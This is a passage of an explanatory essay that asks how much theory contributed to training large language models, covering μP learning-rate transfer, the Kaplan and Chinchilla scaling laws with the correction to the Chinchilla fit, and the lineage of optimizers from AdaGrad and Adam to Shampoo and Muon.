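μP's supporters argue that a single learning rate trains some parts of a network too slowly. Zhou and colleagues tested this by searching for a separate best rate for the output layer, for the experts and their gate, for the remaining hidden layers, and for the embeddings. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens with these four rates. In the middle and later stages of training, its loss differed by no more than 0.01 from that of the same model with the best single rate.

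They also looked for the instability that *Tensor Programs V* had reported under the standard parametrization, where attention scores and outputs blow up as the network gets wider. It didn't appear in their models, which used QK-Norm, a newer component that rescales the two lists of numbers attention compares, so the scores can't grow without limit. When they left out QK-Norm, the attention scores grew with width again. Developers who adopted QK-Norm therefore removed one of the problems μP solves, without changing their learning rates. This could explain why μP helped more in 2022 than it does in a current model.

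### Which part of μP does the work?

μP changes four things at once, and Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of the old and new rules. They trained GPT-style models from 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, the largest with about 1 billion parameters, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. For every combination, they measured three things: how closely the loss followed a smooth formula in width and learning rate, whether a mistake in the predicted rate mattered less in wider models, and how much loss the combination would cost in the limit of infinite width.

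The standard parametrization did better than its reputation suggests. Its best learning rate stabilized as the width grew, and its limiting loss was only slightly worse than μP's. But training was unstable near the best rate, which made the loss curves noisy, and the smooth formula fit them with an error about three times as large as μP's. A developer who relied on such curves could easily choose the wrong rate.

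Raising the embedding learning rate alone removed almost all of this disadvantage, and the standard parametrization then matched μP on all three measures. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the embedding learning rate in μP, the instability appeared there too. They also switched the rate partway through training. A lower rate early in a μP run left a loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 at the end, and a higher rate early in a standard run stabilized it. They found a similar effect in image classifiers, where the first layer plays the role of the embeddings.

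The other changes mattered less, and not always in the expected way. The starting weights of the last layer made almost no difference, probably because developers begin training with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, which makes up for poor starting weights. A higher learning rate for LayerNorm made the standard parametrization less stable. Changing only the attention factor, in either parametrization, made wide models more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. But every attention head had 64 numbers at every width, so the two attention rules always differed by a factor of 8, and these experiments can't test μP's claim about how the factor should change with head size.

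Kalra and Barkeshli conclude that the full set of μP rules is excessive for AdamW. They ran each configuration only once, on one dataset and at one depth, and a billion parameters is small by current standards. The embedding result is still fairly secure, since it held when they added the change to one parametrization and when they removed it from the other. It also bears on whether engineers would have found the improvement without μP, because a separate learning rate for embeddings is easy to try.

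### Can both results be right?

Kalra and Barkeshli trace nearly all of μP's advantage to a separate learning rate for the embedding layer, while Zhou and colleagues found that separate rates gave almost no improvement. The two studies tested different things. Zhou and colleagues found the best single rate for each model size, then checked whether separate rates could lower the loss further. Kalra and Barkeshli mainly examined how reliably one can predict the best rate for wider models from small ones, and they too found little difference in final loss between μP and the standard parametrization when each had its best rate. A developer who can measure the best rate close to the target size may not need μP, but one who has to extrapolate from a much narrower model could still benefit.

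The learning rates that Zhou and colleagues found for each part of the network also fit the theory better than their conclusion suggests. The table gives the best rates after 120 billion tokens, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Width | Best single rate | Best embedding rate | Best rate for other hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.75 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 384 | 7.24 | 8.38 | 6.99 |
| 512 | 6.36 | 20.0 | 5.80 |
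| 640 | 5.90 | 11.5 | 4.79 |
| 768 | 5.55 | 10.5 | 3.78 |

At every size, the best learning rate for the embeddings is higher than the best single learning rate, in one case three times as high. It jumps around and doesn't follow the width closely. The rate for the hidden layers, mainly attention, falls steadily as the width grows, and multiplying it by the width gives between 0.27 and 0.31 each time, which is close to the 1/n rule. The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because the wider models were also deeper, and the rate for the experts fell only 1.6-fold instead of the threefold the theory predicts.

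Separate learning rates may have helped so little because the networks were narrow. As width n grows from 256 to 768, the ratio between a rate that should fall as 1/n and one that should stay constant changes by only a factor of three, so a single rate between them can work fairly well for both. From 256 to 12,288, the factor would be 48. QK-Norm probably also made these models less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate.

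### Depth, weight decay and longer runs

Defenders of μP can reply that the 2022 rules were incomplete. Those rules cover width, while developers also make their models deeper and train them for longer. In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues proposed CompleteP, which adds rules for depth and weight decay.

The rule for depth multiplies the output of each block of layers by a factor β before adding it to the running signal:

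x(l+1) = x(l) + β·F(x(l))

If each block can enlarge the signal by a fraction β, then L blocks can enlarge it up to (1 + β)^L times. This limit stays below about 2.7 at any depth if β = 1/L, but if β is fixed at 0.1, it rises from about 2.6 for 10 blocks to about 13,800 for 100. If β falls faster than 1/L, the blocks' combined contribution shrinks toward zero as L grows. Chickering and colleagues obtain the 1/L rule by applying their condition on norms to the whole network, without an extra assumption that Dey and colleagues had needed. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results are not fully independent because one researcher co-wrote both papers.

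Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. In the common PyTorch version of AdamW, each step removes a fraction ηλ of the weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. μP lowers η in hidden layers as 1/n, where n is the network's width, so λ has to rise in proportion to n to keep this fraction the same. Chickering and colleagues tested this on models with 26 to 177 million parameters, not counting embeddings. In one set of runs, the variance of the best learning rate across model sizes was 1.34 under the standard parametrization, 0.048 under ordinary μP and 0.006 when they scaled weight decay as well.

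The rule for weight decay is less certain when the amount of data grows with the model. Kalra and Barkeshli trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio. Without weight decay, errors in the learning rate mattered less in wider models. Adding weight decay removed most of this benefit. Reducing ηλ much more strongly, in proportion to 1/n², made the best learning rate drift less but changed the shape of the loss curve. Kalra and Barkeshli leave the correct rule as an open problem.

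In 2025, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens when the batch size stays the same. This would cut the learning rate by 37 per cent for a run 2.5 times as long. Zhou and colleagues' fitted formula would cut it by 27 per cent.

These extensions don't fully answer the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose μP runs already included rules for depth, weight decay and training length. But combining several rules makes it harder to tell which one failed. Part of μP's disadvantage could come from the gap between the two corrections for training length rather than from the width rule. Copying settings from a narrow model to a much wider one, with depth and training length held fixed, would show whether the width rule is at fault.

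### Grouped-query attention

New model designs also require further work on the theory. In grouped-query attention, several attention heads share the same keys and values, two of the three lists of numbers that attention uses for each token. This saves memory when a model generates text, and Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 all use it. Chickering and colleagues found that the best learning rate under ordinary μP changed with the amount of sharing, even though the usual check for a correct implementation showed no problem.

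Sharing is equivalent to repeating the same key and value weights r times. Chickering and colleagues used the norms of the smaller, unrepeated matrices to derive a learning rate for these weights proportional to (1 + √r)/(2n). With no sharing, r is 1 and the rule reduces to the ordinary one. With r = 8, as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the key and value weights need a rate about 1.9 times as high. The new rule brought the best learning rates much closer together in experiments with r between 1 and 12. It can't explain the results of Zhou and colleagues, because their proxies and targets all had r = 8, so any error would have been the same in both.

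Even with the correct rule, transfer became noisier as more heads shared the same keys and values. Chickering and colleagues suggest that developers who depend on transfer might do better to avoid grouped-query attention. Google researchers had introduced it in 2023, and developers had been training large models with it for about three years before this rule appeared.

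## Are scaling laws a product of theory, and what did they save?

A developer also has to decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling one means halving the other if the compute budget is fixed. Since 2020 developers have used scaling laws to make this choice. These laws draw on earlier theory, but their numbers come from experiments, and an error in the first widely used version wasted compute.

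### Learning curves before language models

A learning curve relates a model's error to the number of examples it has seen. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, physicists derived such curves with methods they had developed for systems of many interacting particles. In a typical calculation, a "student" network learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" network, and the numbers of examples and parameters both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. In some solutions, a sharp transition separates the ratios at which the student can learn the task from those at which it can't. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews this work.

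In simple cases the exponent is easy to derive. If a program estimates the probability of each next word by counting, its estimates are off by about 1/√D after D words. The loss is lowest when the probabilities are exactly right, so near that point the excess loss grows with the square of the error and therefore falls as 1/D.

In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used learning curves to decide which classifiers were worth training on a whole database. They trained the classifiers on small samples and extrapolated the curves. They took the form of the curve from theory and estimated its constants from the samples.

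In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The error followed power laws, as theory had suggested, but the exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, while the theory they consulted gave 0.5 or 1. Ten times as much data removes 68 per cent of the avoidable error if the exponent is 0.5, but only 15 per cent if it is 0.07.

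In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published power laws relating the loss of Transformer language models to parameters, data and compute. They obtained all the exponents by fitting curves to experimental results. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

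### Dividing a compute budget

DeepMind revised this advice two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The three terms come from a standard theoretical decomposition. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for using a network with only N parameters, which can't represent the perfect predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. For two-layer networks, the size penalty should in theory fall as 1/√N, and the data penalty should fall no faster than 1/√D. The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, both below the 1/2 in those rates.

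To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative of L with respect to N to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1 per cent larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1 per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If the two exponents are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, the number of parameters and the number of tokens should each be 3.2 times as large.

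Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two ways that did not use the formula. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. The two methods implied that N should grow as C^0.49 or C^0.50, compared with C^0.46 from the formula and C^0.73 from the 2020 law.

The formula gave a slightly different answer because of a mistake in the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and fitted them again. The original confidence interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, and they calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead researchers then confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The faulty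 constants recommended about 70 tokens per parameter and the corrected ones about 20, in line with the other two methods. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind had tested its advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. The last row of the table uses the original, unrounded constants.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
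|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Size penalty, corrected constants | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, corrected constants | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, corrected constants | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss, original constants | 1.967 | 1.921 |

Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's split between parameters and data was almost optimal. For Gopher, 1 per cent more data would have helped nearly three times as much as 1 per cent more parameters. A model with 47 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.0. The same calculation gives 3.1 with the original constants and 3.9 with the rounded values printed in the DeepMind paper. Gundlach and colleagues'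 3.7-fold estimate for rebalancing is near the top of this range, but the corrected fit suggests the true saving for a model like Gopher was closer to 2.

Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Better allocation explains only part of the difference, because DeepMind had also switched from Adam to AdamW and kept a more precise copy of the weights. Together these changes clearly lowered the loss in a 680-million-parameter model. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of allocation better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, the best size according to their own analysis, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the best size according to the 2020 law. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

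The saving on running the model was larger than the saving on training it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Chinchilla needs 140 billion operations where Gopher needs 560 billion. Developers who expect many users now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, accepting a higher loss for the training budget in return for a model that costs less to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio of 20 isn't universal either, since DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that better data favours fewer tokens per parameter.

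### What the 2020 law got wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error mainly on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through long runs, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also small, many with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann's team found that the best model size doesn't exactly follow a power law. Extrapolating from small models therefore gives the wrong size for large ones.

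Later work attributed more of the discrepancy between the two laws to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings make up most of the parameters in a small model. A Transformer with a width of 256, 4 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has roughly 3 million parameters outside the embeddings and 13 million in them. With a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, it has 201 million outside and 51 million in them. The full count rises 16-fold, but the count without embeddings rises 64-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer Transformers by changing only how they counted parameters.

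A third problem was the warm-up, the early part of training in which the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's team used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly with model size than it does. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues moved from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's by correcting the warm-up, counting the computation in the last layer, and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run was not essential, so DeepMind's explanation of Kaplan's error was partly wrong, although its own law was right.

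The error lasted 26 months, from January 2020 to March 2022. The formula suggests that it wasted a larger share of compute as models grew. With a better split, developers could have matched the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 60 per cent of its compute, and that of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, with about a third. These figures are only approximate because they extrapolate far beyond the models used in the fit.

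Kaplan's 2020 law was not the only cause of this waste. Under the law, each larger model needed somewhat more data, but developers mostly kept to the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, so by the law it needed about 30 per cent more tokens than GPT-3, but its developers used 10 per cent fewer.

### Would a working theory have caught the error?

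The classical theory would have been a better guide to scaling than the 2020 measurements. It predicts that both exponents are one half, which implies that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, as DeepMind found. This agreement was partly luck, since both predicted exponents were too high and the growth rates came out right only because they depend on the ratio of the exponents. Nobody had good reason in 2020 to trust a result for two-layer networks over measurements of real Transformers.

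Kaplan's team did find a warning sign when they compared their own laws. Their compute law predicted that loss would keep falling steadily, but under their allocation rule, the amount of data grew only slowly. At about a trillion parameters, the predicted loss would fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed for that amount of text. They suggested that the laws must break down before that point, perhaps because models would by then have extracted most of the predictable information in text. A theory that linked the laws might have led someone to question the allocation rule instead.

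Knowing the exponents would not have been enough to choose a model's size. They determine how fast N and D should grow with compute, but the right size at a given compute budget also depends on A and B, through G. No theory predicts A and B for language models. If a theorist knew the exponents exactly but had the ratio A/B wrong by a factor of two, the recommended model would be 2.6 times too large or too small.

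A complete theory would have exposed the mistake, but so would modest experiments that checked the embedding count and the warm-up. Barkeshli and colleagues needed only two-layer models that read 100 tokens at a time to show that counting embeddings changes the answer.

### Predictable losses and larger budgets

Scaling laws may have had a larger effect by persuading people to spend more. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI had to commit to a run whose cost Sam Altman, its chief executive, later put at more than $100 million. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes how the company forecast the result. It fitted the formula

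L = a·C^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here b is negative and c is the loss floor. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using results from the run itself, and reports that it predicted the final loss on the company's own code with high accuracy. It also forecast the success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute.

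This is strong evidence that the method worked, although OpenAI reported its own success and withheld the compute figures outsiders would need to repeat the calculation. The GPT-4 Technical Report also says that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A reliable forecast also requires a good learning rate for each model size, and OpenAI may have used μP to choose these rates.

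Lavie and colleagues describe scaling laws as a way to estimate the return on building a larger model or collecting more data. People who raised money for such models have described the laws similarly. In a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that developers could apparently spend any amount and get continuous, predictable gains, and that he saw no reason for the exponential growth in investment to stop soon. Amodei, who helped write the 2020 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that scaling up training smoothly improves results across many tasks. Both men run companies that depend on investors believing this, so their statements are better evidence of how they made the case for funding than of why investors agreed.

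The timing suggests that scaling laws played a more limited role. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the first law for language models appeared, although OpenAI's researchers may already have had early results. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, rapid growth in users gave investors another reason to pay for larger models. Predictability probably mattered most between those dates, when large models had few customers and each new model needed a much larger budget.

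The two effects can at least be compared, because halving the compute needed for a given loss helps a developer as much as doubling the budget. If a company doubled its spending on a run because of the forecasts, they contributed as much to that model as Chinchilla's better allocation would have. Such a doubling seems plausible, since budgets grew by much more than a factor of two, but nobody has measured how much of the growth depended on the forecasts.

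### Theories of the exponents

Most explanations of the power laws came after the first measurements. One assumes that the inputs lie near a d-dimensional surface inside a much larger space of possible inputs. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the network fits a linear function within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the patch's width. The loss above the floor is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

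The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would mean that text has about 11.5 dimensions, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would mean about 53. Much of the difference comes from the loss floor, which Kaplan's formulas left out. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting it can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be. Theorists can't test an explanation of the exponent well when its value depends this much on the fitting method.

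Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn separate skills, or "quanta", starting with the most useful. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−s), a model that has learned the first n skills has excess loss proportional to n^(−s). If n is proportional to the number of parameters, the scaling exponent for model size is s. The model must also see a skill often enough to learn it, so the number of skills it learns from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and the exponent for data is s/(1+s).

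This predicts a relation between the two exponents, which can be checked against the published fits. A size exponent of 0.34 should come with a data exponent of about 0.25. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives a data exponent of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. That is higher than the size exponent, which this simple version of the theory doesn't allow. The original fit gave 0.285, much closer to the prediction, so a mistake in a fit can make a theory look better than it is. Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists trying to explain scaling laws had taken an interest in the original constants.

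Kernel models give exact results because their features stay fixed during training. Suppose the function to be learned is a sum of components, the kth component contributes k^(−1−s) to the loss, and P examples are enough to learn the first P components. The remaining loss then falls as P^(−s). More detailed versions account for how strongly the kernel weights each component. These models can reproduce power laws, but language models learn new features, and Lavie and colleagues note that this can change the exponent.

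The skill and kernel explanations both assume a power law somewhere in the data and derive one for the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this assumption is necessary. They built a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links and trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next step of a random walk along the links. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss followed one closely. The average exponent was 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. At fixed model size, fitting an exponential curve to the losses gave 24 times the squared error of fitting a power law. Power laws in text may still affect the exponents of language models, but they can't be the general reason scaling laws exist.

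Even on this toy task, the exponent differed from the one given by the simplest derivation. Predicting the next step requires only a table of probabilities, and a program that estimated that table by counting steps would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D. The Transformers' excess loss fell more slowly, as D^(−0.75), so the exponent depended on the learner as well as the data.

### Predicting an exponent from text

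The strictest test of these theories is to predict an exponent before anyone measures it. Simon and colleagues think no theory does this reliably yet, but they cite *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) as progress. The paper predicts how loss falls with more data when neither model size nor compute is the constraint.

Their argument concerns how far back a model can usefully look. Words that are far apart are less strongly related, and the strength of the relation falls roughly as n^(−κ), where n is the distance in tokens. With D tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. The model can detect a relation only if it is stronger than the noise, so its usable context grows as D^(1/(2κ)). Longer context also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty above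 the floor falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35 per cent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The loss curves of small Transformers matched both predictions within the margins of error. In a harder test than matching a single slope, they also used the same γ and κ to rescale the separate loss curves for different context lengths, and the curves fell almost on top of one another.

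The prediction still depends on trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't measure the remaining uncertainty for long contexts by counting, because almost every long context is unique, so they estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most text. Other kinds of language model gave similar results. But a developer who has to train a good model to obtain γ could get the scaling exponent directly by training a few smaller ones. On WikiText, the correlations followed two different power laws, and the researchers chose the one for distances up to about 32 tokens, which covers the range their models could use.

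The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context it can reach, so that the remaining loss comes mostly from not using words further back. The experiments support this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. The assumption fails for the random walks, where only the current position matters and all the remaining loss comes from using it imperfectly. The usable context in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time. And because the theory covers only the data exponent, a developer can't use it to decide how to divide a budget.

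### Under both definitions of theory

Under the narrow definition, theory contributed little to Chinchilla. Earlier derivations had given researchers reason to look for power laws, and a standard decomposition supplied the formula's three terms. But DeepMind could have given the same advice without the formula, and none of the formula's exponents or constants came from a derivation. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend dropping the formula because a small neural network fitted their losses better. Some theories of the exponents had appeared by the end of 2020, more than a year before the correction, but DeepMind's advice did not rely on them.

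Under the broad definition, which includes fitted laws, theory helped developers build stronger models. The corrected scaling law roughly halved the compute needed to match Gopher, and DeepMind tested it on a large model straight away. But part of that saving only undid the harm from the earlier law. Without any scaling laws, developers might have trained smaller models on more data from the start, or they might have built oversized models anyway because increasing size had worked so far. The gain from predictable results doesn't depend on which they would have done, because developers could use even an imperfect law to predict that a larger run would lower the loss.

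## Did theory produce better training algorithms?

For about a decade, most developers of large language models trained them with Adam or its variant AdamW, and several have now switched to Muon. Both optimizers descend from methods that theorists derived from mathematical guarantees. There are also theoretical results on how to lower the learning rate during a run, how many examples to process at each step, and how to refine a model by rewarding good answers.

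### From AdaGrad to Adam

In online learning, a branch of theory, a program repeatedly makes a choice and then finds out what it cost. Its regret is the total cost minus the cost of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the costs are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the program uses gradient descent, a standard bound is

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηS/2

where D is the largest distance between two allowed choices, η is the learning rate and S is the sum of the squared gradients. The bound is lowest at η = D/√S, but nobody knows S in advance. In 2011 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer proposed AdaGrad, which uses the sum so far and keeps a separate sum for each parameter:

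θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·gᵢ/√(sum of all gᵢ² so far)

With AdaGrad, a parameter that receives a gradient on only one step in 100 takes steps ten times as large as one that receives an equally large gradient on every step. This suits language, where most words are rare. Google used AdaGrad in 2012 to train networks that were very large at the time.

Since the sum never falls, AdaGrad's steps keep shrinking. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton replaced the sum with a running average that forgets old gradients. He presented this as an improvement on an older heuristic that used only the sign of each gradient, so the formula also had a source outside regret theory. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba combined Hinton's method with momentum, a running average of the gradients themselves, and published the result as Adam in 2014, with a proof that its average regret goes to zero.

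In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in Adam's convergence proof and gave a simple counterexample. Suppose a single parameter must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradients repeat in the order 3, −1, −1. They add up to 1 per cycle, so the parameter should move down to −1. But Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients, which the large gradient has just raised. With no momentum, a very short memory and a learning rate of η, the three steps are about −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η, so the parameter drifts up to 1, the worst possible value.

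Reddi and colleagues also proposed a corrected version with a valid guarantee. Their paper won an award, but few people use the corrected version. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train networks, includes it as an option that is off by default. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that the original Adam can converge if its memory of past gradients is long enough for the problem at hand, which helps explain why engineers rarely had trouble with it. The idea of dividing by past gradients came from the regret bound, but Adam's popularity never depended on its guarantee.

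### From Shampoo to Muon

AdaGrad treats each weight separately. Its theory also covers a version that takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together, but a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and a table of all their pairs would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer proposed Shampoo, which keeps one table for the rows of the gradient matrix G and one for its columns, about 34 million entries in all:

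L = sum of GGᵀ, R = sum of GᵀG, step = −η·L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4)

Shampoo also has a proven regret bound. It takes more memory and computation than Adam, and it was hard to run on many chips at once.

If Shampoo uses only the current gradient, G, its formula becomes much simpler. Like any matrix, G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which G stretches vectors in different directions. Each of the two tables contributes the inverse square root of these factors, so the two together cancel Σ and leave UVᵀ. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon takes the same step, but applies it to the momentum matrix instead of the gradient. UVᵀ is also the orthogonal matrix nearest to G, meaning the nearest matrix that leaves all lengths unchanged.

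Suppose the momentum matrix M for a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the rows (4, 1) and (7, 4). It turns the vector (2, 1) into (9, 18), which is nine times as long, and (1, −2) into (2, −1), which is the same length. The singular values are therefore 9 and 1. The nearest orthogonal matrix has the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). It turns (2, 1) into (1, 2) and (1, −2) into (2, −1), so the outputs point in the same directions as M's but are the same length as the inputs. An update proportional to M would mostly change how the layer responds to inputs like (2, 1), whereas Muon's update, based on the orthogonal matrix, changes its response to both kinds of input equally.

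The argument for this step starts with how an update affects the layer's output. Changing the weights by Δ changes the output for an input x by Δx. The spectral norm of Δ, its largest singular value, limits the size of that change for any input of a given length. For a small update, the loss falls by about the sum of the products of matching entries in G and −Δ. Among all updates with a spectral norm of η, −ηUVᵀ gives the largest estimated fall, which is η times the sum of G's singular values.

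If M is the gradient in the example, Muon's update lowers the estimated loss by 10η. An update proportional to M with the same spectral norm lowers it by 82/9, or about 9.1η. An Adam-like method that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries would give a matrix of equal entries, which lowers it by 8η. The argument does not establish that the spectral norm is the right thing to limit. It also ignores noise, although equalizing the singular values can amplify directions in which the gradient is mostly noise. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether Muon trained networks better.

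Computing U and V exactly is slow on the chips used for training, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then applies the following rule five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

In the example, the singular values start at 0.99 and 0.11 and end at about 0.70 and 0.75. The resulting matrix is only roughly orthogonal, but the ratio between its singular values has fallen from nine to almost one. When Khona and colleagues used an exactly orthogonal matrix, the loss was slightly lower.

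### Did the argument come before the method?

David Carlson and colleagues published the essential idea in 2015 under the name spectral descent. They derived an update proportional to UVᵀ from a spectral-norm bound on the loss, and reported faster training on small networks. Few people used it over the next nine years. Adam had just appeared and was much easier to run, while spectral descent required an approximate decomposition of each gradient matrix.

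Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse returned to it in September 2024. They showed that Adam and Shampoo, without their running averages, each take the step that lowers the loss fastest when the step's size, measured by some norm, is limited. They also suggested computing UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. Keller Jordan tried a version of this in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), including Bernstein and Newhouse, claimed that the resulting optimizer was over 30 per cent more sample-efficient, meaning it needed at least 23 per cent fewer samples for the same result.

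Muon therefore passes the precedence test, and it is theory in the narrow sense. But Jordan chose the polynomial's coefficients for speed, and his contest gave people a reason to believe in a method they had ignored. Convergence analyses came later, and *A Note on the Convergence of Muon* (Li and Hong, 2025) was one of the first.

As with Adam, there is also a negative result for Muon. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) proved that Muon can fail even at estimating the average of a set of numbers. When the weight matrix is a single number, the nearest orthogonal matrix is the gradient's sign. Suppose nine numbers in ten are 0 and the tenth is 10. The average is 1, but if Muon processes one number at a time without momentum, nine steps in ten point towards 0, and it settles there. Momentum and larger batches reduce the error, but for almost every batch size, Muon still does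 not converge to the right answer when the numbers are skewed. Do and colleagues also proved, for a class of simple problems, that large batches make the error as small as desired, and language model developers use batches of millions of tokens.

### Who uses Muon, and what does it save?

Muon's use at large scale is well documented. In early 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon matched AdamW's loss with about 52 per cent as much training compute, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot then used a variant called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. MuonClip shrinks some attention weights when attention scores grow too large. Muon had made this problem worse, and the spectral-norm argument had not predicted it.

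*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek chose Muon for its faster convergence and better stability. DeepSeek limits attention scores with a normalization similar to QK-Norm, so it doesn't need Moonshot's correction. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model trained mainly with Muon, using Moonshot's correction. Do and colleagues report that the highest-scoring language models with disclosed optimizers all used AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and that Muon and its variants were heavily overrepresented. However, companies that publish their methods may not be typical of the frontier, and popularity is weak evidence of a large gain.

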